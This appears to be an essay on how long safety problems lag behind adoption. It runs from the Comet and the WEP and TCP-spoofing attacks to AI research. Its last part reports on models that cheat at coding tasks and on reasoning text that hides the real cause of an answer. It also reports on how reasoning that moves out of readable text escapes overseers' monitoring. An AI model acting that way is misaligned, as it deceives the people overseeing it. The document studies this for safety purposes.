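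In the test by Atkinson and colleagues, one crack took 794 cycles to grow from a fifth of an inch to the point of failure. To have two chances of finding it, inspectors would have to look about every 400 flights. A crack in the cabin tested at Farnborough, where the wings were loaded too, grew two to six times as fast, which cuts the interval to between about 65 and 200 flights. BOAC would have had to strip the paint from every window corner of its Comets every one to three months, which would have cost more than a thicker skin.

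On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its cabin roof in flight. A flight attendant died, but the crew landed the aircraft. It had made nearly 90,000 flights. The glue in a joint between skin panels had failed, leaving the rivets to carry the load, and small cracks had formed at many of the rivet holes.

Engineers had designed crack-stoppers and inspection schedules for one main crack with sound metal around it. But a row of short cracks can join and tear like the perforations between stamps, before any of them is long enough for an inspector to find easily. Engineers call this widespread fatigue damage. It becomes more likely with age, so they had little warning of it from tests on new designs.

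### The six dates

| Date | Fatigue in jet airliner cabins |
|---|---|
| First use | May 1952 |
| Use by half the relevant users | By the mid-1960s on long-distance routes |
| First serious harm | January 1954, near Elba |
| Accepted explanation | September 1954 at Farnborough; February 1955 in the official report |
| Available remedy | 1954–55: lower stress in the skin, and fatigue tests on a separate, complete cabin |
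| Remedy in general use | From 1958, as airlines bought the new jets |

The Comet does not fit the pattern by these dates, although people often cite it as a typical case. Specialists agreed on the cause several years before jets carried half the airlines' long-distance passengers. Farnborough finished its report eight months after the Elba accident and within weeks of receiving the roof fragment.

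Comets had flown about 10 million miles when the government grounded them. If every flight had carried 35 people, as the one lost near Elba did, that would be 350 million person-miles, less than 2 percent of the travel on western steamboats between 1825 and 1852. The total was small partly because the Comet had no rival in service. If Boeing and Douglas had been selling jets with similar cabins in 1952, many more people would have flown in them before anyone found the fault.

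Widespread fatigue damage fits the pattern much better, because engineers gave it serious attention only after the Aloha accident, more than twenty years after most long-distance passengers had moved to jets.

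## How did the internet and Wi-Fi spread before they were secure?

The British government withdrew the Comet's certificate four days after the second one broke up. Hardly anyone has that kind of control over a computer network, but the managers of the ARPANET, the American military research network that grew into the internet, had it for a while. In 1983 they used it to force every computer on the network to switch to a new protocol, TCP/IP, which had no encryption.

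### A deadline for a few hundred computers

The ARPANET's computers originally communicated through the Network Control Protocol (NCP), which relied on the network to deliver every packet of data in order. Radio and satellite links lose packets, so NCP could not work across them. With TCP/IP, the computers at each end detect missing packets and resend them, so the same traffic can cross very different networks. In a 1977 demonstration, a vehicle on a Californian freeway exchanged data with a computer at the University of Southern California over a route that used radio and satellite links and passed through London.

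*NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set 1 January 1983 as the date for a complete switch from NCP to TCP/IP. Each organisation had to start converting its own hosts by January 1982, including their software for remote login, file transfer and mail. New hosts were to use TCP/IP only. In the meantime, a few relay hosts running both protocols would convert between them. To copy a file from an old host to a new one, a user had to log in to a relay, copy the file there and then copy it to the new host.

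Postel worried that the relays might be overloaded. As a rough measure of their load, he multiplied the number of hosts that had only NCP by the number that had only TCP/IP. He guessed that this product would peak in September 1982 at 85 × 45, or 3,825. If the first 200 hosts had split evenly between the protocols, the product would have been 10,000. A host with both protocols needed no relay, so the plan depended on most old hosts adding TCP/IP well before they gave up NCP.

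The managers also rehearsed the deadline. BTW Media, which draws on the network's official newsletters, reports that the ARPANET's switching computers refused all NCP traffic for four hours in October 1982, a day in November and two days in December, cutting off anyone who had not converted. Even so, the conversion was still "far from complete at all sites" on 23 December, according to a notice in *Arpanet Protocol Thread*, a collection of messages from Carnegie Mellon University. The university had reasonably stable TCP/IP contact with only a handful of other places.

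In *Question*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Malis (2020) recalls spending New Year's Day at the operations centre, blocking NCP one host at a time and taking calls from unhappy site managers. Sites could apply for more time if they gave a reason and a conversion date. In mid-January the network's managers published a list of 44 addresses that still had permission to use NCP, roughly a fifth of the 200 or so ARPANET addresses in the host directory. Most had permission until 1 February, and some until as late as May. Alex McKenzie, another ARPANET engineer, says the conversion ended in June.

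Each week a survey tried to connect to every listed host over TCP/IP. Westine, Smallberg and Postel (1983), in *Summary of Smallberg surveys*, report that 95 of 314 hosts accepted a remote login on 28 December, 151 of 315 on 4 January and 190 of 325 on 22 February. About 37 hosts had special purposes and would never have answered, so the February figure is about two thirds of the possible total. Some of the other hosts that did not answer were switched off, and many listed hosts were on networks that the ARPANET's managers did not control. The jump in the first week of January still shows that the deadline worked.

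The switch to TCP/IP made little difference to some hosts. Braden (2013), in *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*, remembers it as "pretty much a non-event" for the central computer at the University of California, Los Angeles, which had been running his version of TCP/IP for years.

### Where security came among the design goals

David Clark, who took charge of the TCP/IP architecture in 1981, published a paper on its design goals in 1988. The main aim was to connect existing networks. He ranked seven others below it:

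1. Keep communicating when networks or gateways fail.
2. Support several types of service.
3. Accommodate many kinds of network.
4. Let different organisations manage their own parts.
5. Be cost-effective.
6. Make it easy to attach a host.
7. Account for the resources that people use.

The list of goals does not include security. The first goal came from planning for war, but the paper did not discuss failures that an attacker causes from inside the network. Clark later found it odd that the word "security" had not come up, and he put security first on a new list he drew up around 2008.

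The goals he did list helped the internet spread. A network had to do very little to join, and attaching a host was meant to be easy, which kept the expense and effort of switching low. The design also required more trust in the hosts, because the hosts, not the network, kept track of each conversation. This worked well while the people running the hosts were trustworthy.

### Did the designers know?

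The early internet's developers certainly knew that outsiders could read unencrypted traffic, because several people were already working on encryption. According to *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017), the contractor BBN developed an encryption device called the private line interface around 1973. According to Keyed In, it let military users send secret messages over the shared network without imposing the same security on everyone else. The historian Bradley Fidler, cited in Xconomy's *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019), says the encryption system was operational by 1976. In *Separation of TCP and IP*, Auerbach (2022) recalls trying in 1974 to add end-to-end encryption to a very early TCP network for an unnamed "three letter agency".

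Vint Cerf, who designed TCP with Robert Kahn, has given several explanations for why the public version lacked encryption. In Scientific American's *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, he says he began working with the National Security Agency (NSA) on a secure internet in 1975, but all the suitable equipment was classified. In another interview with the magazine, he said he could not even tell his friends about the secure version. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first exchanging a key in private, was only a mathematical proposal in 1976. A practical method, RSA, appeared around the time Cerf's group finalized the standard in 1978.

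Cerf was also in a hurry. KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws* quotes him as saying he had spent five years on the project and wanted to see whether it worked. He said stopping to add public-key encryption would not have helped, "and so we didn't". Cloudmark's *Father of the Internet” wasn’t thinking about attacks* reports a talk in which he said he had assumed the Defense Department would encrypt every link.

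These reasons are compatible, though all of them are recollections from decades later. David Reed, another protocol designer, made a more serious but second-hand charge. Boing Boing (2002) quotes him as saying he was told that the NSA had warned against building security into TCP/IP. Atkinson (2001), in *Re: Reed's views*, replied that the Defense Department itself developed end-to-end encryption for the internet protocol and deployed it in the 1980s, though only to a limited extent because it was expensive and the threat environment was different. His reply does not rule out pressure to keep encryption away from civilians.

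The designers therefore understood the risk of eavesdropping but left it for later, which was a defensible choice for an experiment with a few hundred computers. In October 1983 the ARPANET split in two, as Telepolis' *Celebrating the Birthday of the Internet* describes, and the military protected its computers by moving them to a separate network called MILNET. The research network kept growing without encryption.

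### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It got in through a debugging feature in a mail program, through a service that accepted more input than it had room for, and by guessing passwords. Morris had made each copy check whether the machine already had one. But he feared that administrators would fake a positive answer, so one time in seven the program kept running anyway. This was far too often, and machines became so overloaded with copies that they stopped working.

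Nobody counted how many computers the worm infected. The usual estimate is 6,000, a tenth of the internet. The US General Accounting Office reported in 1989 that someone had reached this figure by taking the infection rate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about 10 percent of machines, and applying it to the whole network. But the worm could infect only two makes of computer running certain versions of Unix, and the proportion of such machines varied between sites. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated the total at between 1,000 and 3,000.

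The worm exploited holes in programs running on the hosts, so encryption would not have stopped it. Programmers at several universities worked out how it spread and sent out fixes within about a day, although some sites had disconnected themselves and could not receive them. Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency funded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon to coordinate responses to future incidents.

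In April 1989, Steven Bellovin of Bell Labs published a paper describing weaknesses in the internet's protocols that remained even when programmers followed the specifications correctly. Many computers trusted messages based on the address they came from, but a sender could write any address on a packet. TCP provided some protection by accident, because a computer requesting a connection must send back a starting number it receives from the other computer. A forger never sees this number, because it goes to the real owner of the address. But common software increased the number in fixed steps, so a forger could connect once using their real address, note the number and predict the next.

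Morris had described this trick in 1985, three years before his worm. The internet had about 2,000 hosts in 1985 and several million by December 1994, when an intruder used the trick to break into the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher in San Diego. In 1996 Bellovin published a detailed remedy, making the starting numbers unpredictable. In 2001 the researcher Michal Zalewski still found guessable numbers in several widely used systems.

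### How Wi-Fi's encryption failed

Radio passes through walls, so the first Wi-Fi standard, which the engineering body IEEE approved in 1997, included an optional encryption scheme called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). Home users began buying Wi-Fi in 1999, when a faster version of the standard appeared and Apple started selling it for laptops.

WEP used a cipher called RC4, which turns a key into a long stream of random-looking bits. The sender combines the stream with the message, and the receiver generates the same stream and removes it. Any such system becomes insecure if it uses the same stream twice. If an eavesdropper combines two messages encrypted with the same stream, the stream cancels out and leaves a mixture of the two original messages. Anyone who can guess one of them, which is often easy with network traffic, can then read the other.

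Everyone on a WEP network usually shared one key that rarely changed. To vary the stream, WEP added a new 24-bit starting value to the key for each packet, which allowed about 16.8 million different values. A network sending full-sized packets at its top speed of 11 million bits per second would send about 900 packets a second and use up all the values in about five hours. If it picked them at random, there would be an even chance of a repeat after about 4,800 packets, or roughly five seconds. Some network cards counted up from zero every time someone switched them on, so they often reused the low values.

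Jesse Walker of Intel warned the standards committee about the short starting value in October 2000, and researchers at Berkeley published several practical attacks early in 2001. That summer, the cryptographers Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir found a worse flaw, which arose because WEP joined the starting value directly to the secret key and sent that value unencrypted. With certain starting values, the first byte of the stream leaked information about the key, and an eavesdropper could work out that byte because nearly every packet began in the same way. After collecting a few million packets, an attacker could recover the whole key. Making the key longer hardly helped, because the attack recovered it a byte at a time.

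Within weeks, free programs let anyone with a laptop do this. By 2007, researchers in Darmstadt could succeed half the time with only about 40,000 packets and in less than a minute.

The Wi-Fi flaw was partly an old problem, the reuse of keys. American codebreakers had read Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviets had used some of their keys twice. The leak in RC4 was newer, though other cryptographers had pointed out weak keys in the cipher in 1995. It seems fair to blame the key reuse on a failure to consult the right people, and the RC4 leak at least partly on ignorance.

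### Why WEP lasted

By 2001 people had bought millions of Wi-Fi devices, many of them with RC4 built into their chips and too little computing power for a stronger cipher. The industry therefore released a stopgap, Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), in 2003. It still used RC4 but mixed a new key for every packet and had a 48-bit starting value, so most old devices could run it after a software update. The full replacement, WPA2, followed in 2004 and used a much stronger cipher, which often required new hardware.

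An update helps only if the manufacturer writes it and the owner installs it. Most people saw no reason to update a router that worked, since an eavesdropper leaves no sign. One old device could keep a whole network on weaker encryption, because the router generally had to use an encryption method that all of its devices supported. The original Nintendo DS, a games console released in late 2004, supported only WEP. A family that wanted to play online with it had to leave the house's Wi-Fi on WEP or buy a second router.

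In shops, the old devices were tills and hand-held barcode scanners. In July 2005 thieves broke into the network of the American retailer TJX, apparently through the WEP-protected Wi-Fi of a store in Minnesota. Over the next year and a half they stole at least 45.7 million card numbers by the company's count, and 94 million according to banks that sued it. TJX began moving its stores to WPA in October 2005 and finished in January 2007, after the thefts had come to light. After June 2010, the payment card industry prohibited WEP in systems that handle card data.

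### Twenty years to encrypt web pages

Web pages, like other internet traffic, originally travelled unencrypted. In 1995 Netscape, which made the leading browser at the time, released an encryption protocol called SSL. It later became TLS, and pages that use it have addresses beginning with "https". Banks and shops soon used it for payments, but most other sites did not use it.

In the threshold model, browsers were a perfect converter because they opened encrypted and unencrypted pages equally well, so a site that stayed with plain text lost no visitors. To switch, a site needed a certificate, a file in which a recognised authority confirms who controls the site's address. This typically cost tens or hundreds of dollars a year, and someone had to remember to renew it. Encryption also used to slow servers noticeably, although when Google encrypted all of Gmail in 2010, it found that the extra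 work took less than 1 percent of its processors' time.

The risk became harder to ignore in October 2010, when the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a browser add-on that let anyone in a café take over other customers' Facebook accounts through open Wi-Fi. A few months later, internet providers in Tunisia were inserting code into Facebook's unencrypted login page to steal users' passwords. Large sites began to encrypt all their traffic, and more followed after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013.

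Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and a program on the server obtains them automatically. The authority sends the program a random code, the program places it on the site, and the authority checks that it is there. This proves that the requester controls the site. The certificates lasted 90 days, and the program renewed them.

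Browser makers then began to penalize sites that had not switched to encryption. In January 2017, Google's Chrome browser started labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

About 40 percent of the pages Firefox users loaded were encrypted when Let's Encrypt opened, and the share passed half in January 2017. By 2025 it was around 80 percent, while Google reported 95 to 99 percent for Chrome, depending on the operating system. Free certificates probably explain less of this increase than people often think, because page loads are concentrated on a few huge sites that could always afford certificates. Small sites benefited much more, but they account for few page loads. Encryption protects only the connection, so a fraudulent site can still have a valid certificate.

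### The six dates

| Date | Forged TCP connections | WEP on Wi-Fi | Unencrypted web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | By 1981 | 1997–99 | 1991 |
| Use by half the relevant users | January 1983, among listed hosts | About 2005, among laptop owners | About 2000, among American adults |
| First serious harm | December 1994 | 2005, TJX | Uncertain; by 2011 in Tunisia |
| Accepted explanation | 1985–89 | 2001 | Before the web existed |
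| Available remedy | 1996 | 2003–04 | 1995 |
| Remedy in general use | After 2001 | About 2010 | From 2017 |

(The date for laptops is approximate, and the harms are the first large ones known to the public. Eavesdroppers may have done damage earlier without anyone noticing.)

All three cases fit the pattern if the lag is measured until a remedy was in general use. If it is measured only until someone explained the danger, just the forged connections fit, because researchers had broken WEP several years before most laptop owners used Wi-Fi, and the danger of sending plain text was known before the web existed.

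The flaws were found somewhere between the start of wide use and about six years later. Replacing the flawed systems described in Bellovin's paper took at least twelve years from its publication, replacing WEP took about nine, and replacing plain-text web pages took more than twenty. Research into WEP after 2001 mainly produced faster ways to break it.

The ARPANET's managers changed protocols in fourteen months because they could block traffic from anyone who did not switch. Nobody had that power over home routers, so WEP often stayed in use until the owner bought a new router. By 2017, a few browser makers had nearly that much power over websites, because a warning in Chrome reached most of a site's visitors at once.

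## How quickly does AI research change its methods, and when is safety studied?

An AI laboratory that switches to a new kind of model can still read the same papers, enter the same contests and sell to the same customers. The network term in the threshold model is therefore close to zero. Each laboratory weighs the gain only against the resources it needs to switch, mostly computing time and the hours its researchers spend learning the new method. When the gain has been large, most of a research field has switched within a year or two.

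### Image recognition after 2012

In the yearly ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, every team used the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs to build a program that sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if all five of its guesses for a photograph were wrong. The best error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto reached 15.3 percent, while the runner-up had 26.2 percent.

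Their program, AlexNet, was a deep neural network. It passed each picture through several layers of simple calculations, and training adjusted millions of numbers in those layers to improve its answers. Most other teams had chosen by hand which edges and textures their programs would detect.

Olga Russakovsky and the contest's other organisers later wrote that the vast majority of entries from the 24 teams in 2013 used deep networks, as did almost all of the 36 teams in 2014. The winning error rate fell to 11.7 percent in 2013 and 6.7 percent in 2014. AlexNet led nearly every team to switch to deep networks, even though it was not one of AI Impacts' great jumps.

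Switching took little time or money. Krizhevsky had trained the network in about six days on two video game graphics cards, which sold for around $500 each. He also published his code. By the end of 2013, anyone could download Caffe, a free program from Berkeley, along with a trained network to adapt to their own pictures. A team whose first attempt failed could try again many times before the next contest. Researchers who switched gave up years of skill in designing features by hand.

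Yann LeCun trained a network similar to AlexNet to read handwritten digits in 1989, but for another two decades researchers lacked the labelled pictures and computing power to show what such networks could do on ordinary photographs.

### Adversarial examples

In December 2013, weeks after that year's contest results, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported a weakness in image-classifying networks. For photographs that a network classified correctly, they had a computer search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong answer. The changes were too slight for a person to see, yet AlexNet labelled the altered pictures, including one of a school bus, as ostriches. Other networks that the researchers had trained separately often misclassified the same altered pictures. The researchers called such pictures adversarial examples.

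A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation. A colour picture 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight whose average size is 0.01 and adds up the results. Shifting every number by 0.004, about one step of brightness, in the direction that pushes the total towards the wrong answer changes the total by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 6. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and change it by about 0.02. Because a picture has so many pixels, tiny changes that all push the total the same way can outweigh the effect of what the picture shows.

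The hazard was only partly new. Computer scientists had been studying how spammers get past filters since at least 2004, and earlier in 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues had fooled several kinds of classifier, including small neural networks. But these researchers worked mainly in computer security, unlike most people entering ImageNet.

Specialists described the problem almost immediately after the 2013 contest and had a plausible explanation within about a year, although they kept arguing about the details. Controlling it has been much harder. Training a network on altered pictures helps, but usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary ones. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and a seventh in part.

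Few people are known to have been harmed by adversarial examples, though the safety lag might seem long. Justin Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Attackers usually have easier methods than invisible changes to pixels, so adversarial examples are better evidence of how little researchers understood their networks than of real-world harm.

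### Two changes in machine translation

Until about 2015, most translation programs relied on phrase tables, large lists of phrases in one language with their likely equivalents in another. A recurrent neural network instead reads a sentence one word at a time, updating an internal state, and then produces the translation from that state.

Philipp Koehn, who helped run the yearly WMT translation contest, describes how quickly entrants switched to neural systems. The only purely neural system entered in 2015 was competitive, but older systems did better. In 2016, neural systems won for almost every language pair. In 2017, almost all the entries were neural, and in 2018 most of them used a newer neural design, the transformer.

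Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer in June 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each word in a transformer can draw directly on every other word through a calculation called attention, so a computer can train on all the words of a sentence at once, whereas a recurrent network has to take them in order. On a standard English–German translation test, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100, the transformer scored 28.4. The best earlier combination of several systems had scored 26.4. Training took three and a half days on eight chips. A smaller version trained in twelve hours and still outscored all earlier systems.

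Google released the transformer's code. Someone who had built a recurrent translation system in 2016 could switch to the transformer by replacing only the model and keeping the same translated texts, chips and scoring program.

Neural translation was hazardous because its mistakes read well. In a 2017 paper, Koehn and Rebecca Knowles showed that a neural system trained on medical documents translated the German for "Look around you" as the title of a work programme for 2002. The phrase-table system left some of the German words untranslated, so readers could at least see that something had gone wrong. Google had moved eight language pairs to neural translation in November 2016, so millions of people were already using the method when the paper appeared.

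### Were transformers a sudden break?

Some researchers see the transformer as one step in a steady series. Attention dates from 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added it to a recurrent network. In 2018 a Google team led by Mia Chen gave recurrent networks the training techniques that had arrived with the transformer, and the improved networks beat the transformer on two standard translation tests. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months since 2012. They estimated that the transformer's contribution was equal to nearly two years of that progress, a lot for one idea but a small part of the total.

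Hans Gundlach and colleagues challenged this view in 2025. They retrained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and could explain only a small fraction of the gain Ho's team had estimated. They then compared transformers with recurrent networks at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the computing power used. They estimate that the switch from recurrent networks to transformers accounts for most of the improvement between 2012 and 2023 when measured on the largest models.

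The two sides are partly measuring different things. In 2017, the transformer raised translation scores by two points and shortened training. Nobody could have measured its advantage on models a thousand times larger, because nobody had built any. Gundlach's result seems the better guide to why the transformer mattered, and Chen's to how it looked to the people adopting it. This is a problem for safety, because a change of method can look modest when researchers adopt it and have much larger effects later.

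AI researchers also keep some methods for a long time. Most leading language models still use some form of transformer nine years after its introduction, despite many proposed successors. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that ideas often win because they suit the available chips and software, and that it has become more expensive to try ideas that don't. This is a form of lock-in. Transformers run well on graphics chips and manufacturers design new chips to run transformers, so a rival has to be better by enough to make up for running slowly.

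### Reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Earlier language models could write out their working when asked, but OpenAI trained o1 to do so at length by rewarding correct final answers. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, OpenAI's previous model solved 12 percent of the problems on average and o1 solved 74 percent.

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had preview versions of reasoning models by the end of November, and Google followed in December. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its trained R1 model, which did about as well as o1, and the method used to make it. Anthropic released a reasoning model in February, so the leading developers made the change in less than six months.

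DeepSeek started from a language model it had already built and later put the cost of the extra training at $294,000. Copying cost even less. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing open model on 1,000 worked examples in 26 minutes on sixteen chips.

Ordinary users moved more slowly than developers. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the share of free ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had just risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent. Among Plus subscribers it had risen from 7 to 24 percent. By the end of that year, reasoning models handled more than half of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace that mainly serves developers.

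| Change of method | Result that set it off | Most of the field had moved | Hazard described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks for images | October 2012 | Late 2013 | December 2013 |
| Recurrent networks for translation | 2014–15 | 2016–17 | 2017 |
| Transformers for translation | June 2017 | 2018 | 2017, in recurrent networks |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | February 2025 | 2023, in earlier models |

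The last entry refers to work by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave language models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models became more likely to answer "A", but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. So before anyone had sold a reasoning model, researchers knew that written reasoning could leave out the real cause of an answer.

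### Why developers want to read a model's reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. The model produces one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token it passes information through a fixed stack of layers. This limits how many operations it can do in a row before it has to write something down. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay on whether models will stop reasoning in text, gives the example of a Chinese open model with 94 layers. At five operations a layer, it can do 470 operations in a row for each token.

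In an example from Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, a model has to find two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. It tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, and then tries 3 and 7. The model uses the lines it has already written to produce the next one, so the text serves as its working memory. Over 1,000 tokens, a 94-layer model could perform a chain of up to 470,000 operations.

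Developers can also read this text, which helps them judge what a model is doing and whether it is working as intended. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, calls the degree to which they can do this "monitorability" in its *Technical primer* (2026). In an early OpenAI study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to monitor the reasoning of another as it did programming tasks. This caught cheating far more effectively than monitoring only the model's actions, even when the monitor was the weaker of the two models.

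In July 2025 some forty researchers from rival companies, universities and the British government published a paper on the method. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gave two reasons why it works. On hard tasks a transformer has to write its reasoning down, because any long series of steps must pass through the text. On easier tasks it often does so anyway, because it learned the habit from human writing. The first reason is the stronger one for safety, since the most serious misbehaviour probably needs careful planning. The researchers conceded that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and that harmless-looking text does not prove that a model is harmless.

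Korbak and colleagues called this a "new and fragile opportunity" in their paper's subtitle. Training that rewards only correct answers might let the reasoning text drift away from readable English, and training the text to look good might make it a less accurate account of the model's reasoning. They also warned that users of new architectures that reason internally might lose the benefit altogether. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and take it into account before building a model on such a design.

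### How recurrent depth works

Recurrent depth is a design in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times, so that more reasoning happens without text. Engineers also call such a model a looped transformer, and the idea goes back to at least 2018. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026 that sends each token through its 22 blocks of layers twice.

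A looped model stores about half as many numbers in its blocks as a conventional model with 44 separate blocks. It still carries out all 44 steps, so it needs as much calculation, and it uses as much memory to store information about earlier tokens. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass through the blocks added little benefit and slowed training.

The fairest test compares looped and conventional models on the same computing budget. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, *SMELT*, that compared models of about the same size that used about the same amount of calculation per token. The researchers estimated that the looped models needed 6.8 to 18 percent less computing power in training to do equally well, which would save $68 million to $180 million on a training run costing $1 billion.

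### The dispute over Astra

The Information reported on 1 September 2026, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and one of Korbak's co-authors, wrote that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, called it a very small but potentially significant step.

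Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down most of any long piece of reasoning. The 94-layer model mentioned earlier would do 940 operations per token if it made two passes through its layers. The *13 Arguments* essay counts a model as reasoning outside text only if it can do more than 10,000 operations in a row without writing, which would take the 94-layer model about 21 passes.

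Pachocki's answer was informative but hard to check, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. He also did not deny using recurrence. His answer covered only one model, and several critics were more worried about the next ones. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports their fear that other companies would copy OpenAI and go further, until nobody could read the models' reasoning at all. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

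A norm against any step away from readable reasoning is easy to state, and outsiders can notice when a company breaks it. Allowing a factor of two would encourage the next company to ask for three. However, the strict norm would also forbid harmless loops.

Raschka doubts that looping explains much. More capable models tend to write less for the same result because they make fewer false starts, and this was already true of OpenAI's earlier models, which nobody reported were looped. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna needed 80 percent more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to do about equally well. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, an online essay by draganover (2026), also points to capability. It collects evidence that the better a model predicts text after its first stage of training, the more it can later do without writing its reasoning down. If greater capability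 is the main cause, avoiding recurrent depth would slow the loss of readable reasoning but not stop it.

OpenAI has since published a good deal about the trend, but less about Astra's design. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released on 3 September, stated that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol but better aligned, meaning that it more reliably does what people want. Three days later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". One reason he gave is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other programs. Developers have to correct those messages in training, which makes it harder to avoid changing the reasoning too. Another is that models have become much better at answering without written reasoning.

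In November, OpenAI researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

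Korbak and colleagues warned of the hazard fourteen months before Astra's release and named this kind of architecture as one cause. The UK AI Security Institute issued a second warning in May 2026, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on 25 expert interviews. OpenAI almost certainly knew of the first warning, since Pachocki co-wrote it. Constantin (2026) adds in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, under the European Union's code of practice for AI, the reporting Korbak and colleagues requested becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office. The early warning had some effect. OpenAI still released the model, but it measured and published the decline and defended its design as a small departure from the old one.

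### Would a full move away from text be worth it?

A looped transformer still writes out its reasoning. After a full move to what researchers call neuralese, models would carry out long chains of reasoning internally and write only the answer.

The main attraction of reasoning in a model's internal state is that text carries much less information. Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, while an internal state of 4,000 16-bit numbers holds 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Most of those bits may be useless for the next step, so the ratio exaggerates the loss. Still, words that people developed for talking to one another are probably not the best medium for a computer's working memory. A model that could reason in both text and its internal state could also do everything a text-only model can.

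However, transformers won out because they can train on every token of a document at once. If each token's calculation depends on the internal state left by the one before, the computer has to work through an 8,000-token document in 8,000 consecutive steps, which leaves most of its chips' capacity unused. Recurrent depth avoids this slowdown because the loop runs through the layers for each token, not from one token to the next. A gain of 7 to 18 percent can therefore be enough for a company to adopt loops, while a full move to recurrence between tokens would need a much larger gain.

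How much larger depends on how developers divide their computing power. They once put about 100 times as much into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, as into the later training that teaches it to reason. The slow step-by-step calculation is mostly a drawback in pre-training. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a neuralese design doubled the computing power needed for pre-training and halved the amount needed for the later training. With a ratio of 100 to 1, the total would rise from 101 to 200.5, or nearly double. With an equal split, it would rise from 2 to 2.5, or by a quarter. The *13 Arguments* essay notes that one developer, xAI, seems to have reached a roughly equal split with Grok 4 in 2025.

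Training data is also a problem, because nearly all the available text contains reasoning in ordinary language, and no comparable library of internal states exists. Deeper calculation takes longer for each batch of data, so a model trains on less data in a run of fixed length, and companies rarely let a run last more than six months. Researchers have tried to get round these problems by converting a finished transformer, or by training on short chains and hoping the model also works on long ones. According to the essay, neither approach had worked on a large model.

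Readable reasoning also has business value. Programmers use it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and AI developers use it to detect misuse and train later models. OpenAI's customers get less of this benefit because the company has hidden most of its models' reasoning from them since o1. Pachocki says it did this mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to make it look presentable and, to a lesser extent, to stop competitors from copying it. OpenAI still gets the full benefit, which it would lose if it switched to models whose reasoning can't be read.

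So even a developer that cared nothing about safety would have good reasons to stay with text for now, but a large enough gain in capability would outweigh them. According to the essay, companies probably would not keep using readable reasoning if neuralese models were much more capable, and a reader commented that every company would adopt them as soon as the immediate problems were under control. Developers also have less reason to hold back because other people would bear much of the harm from a model that nobody can oversee.

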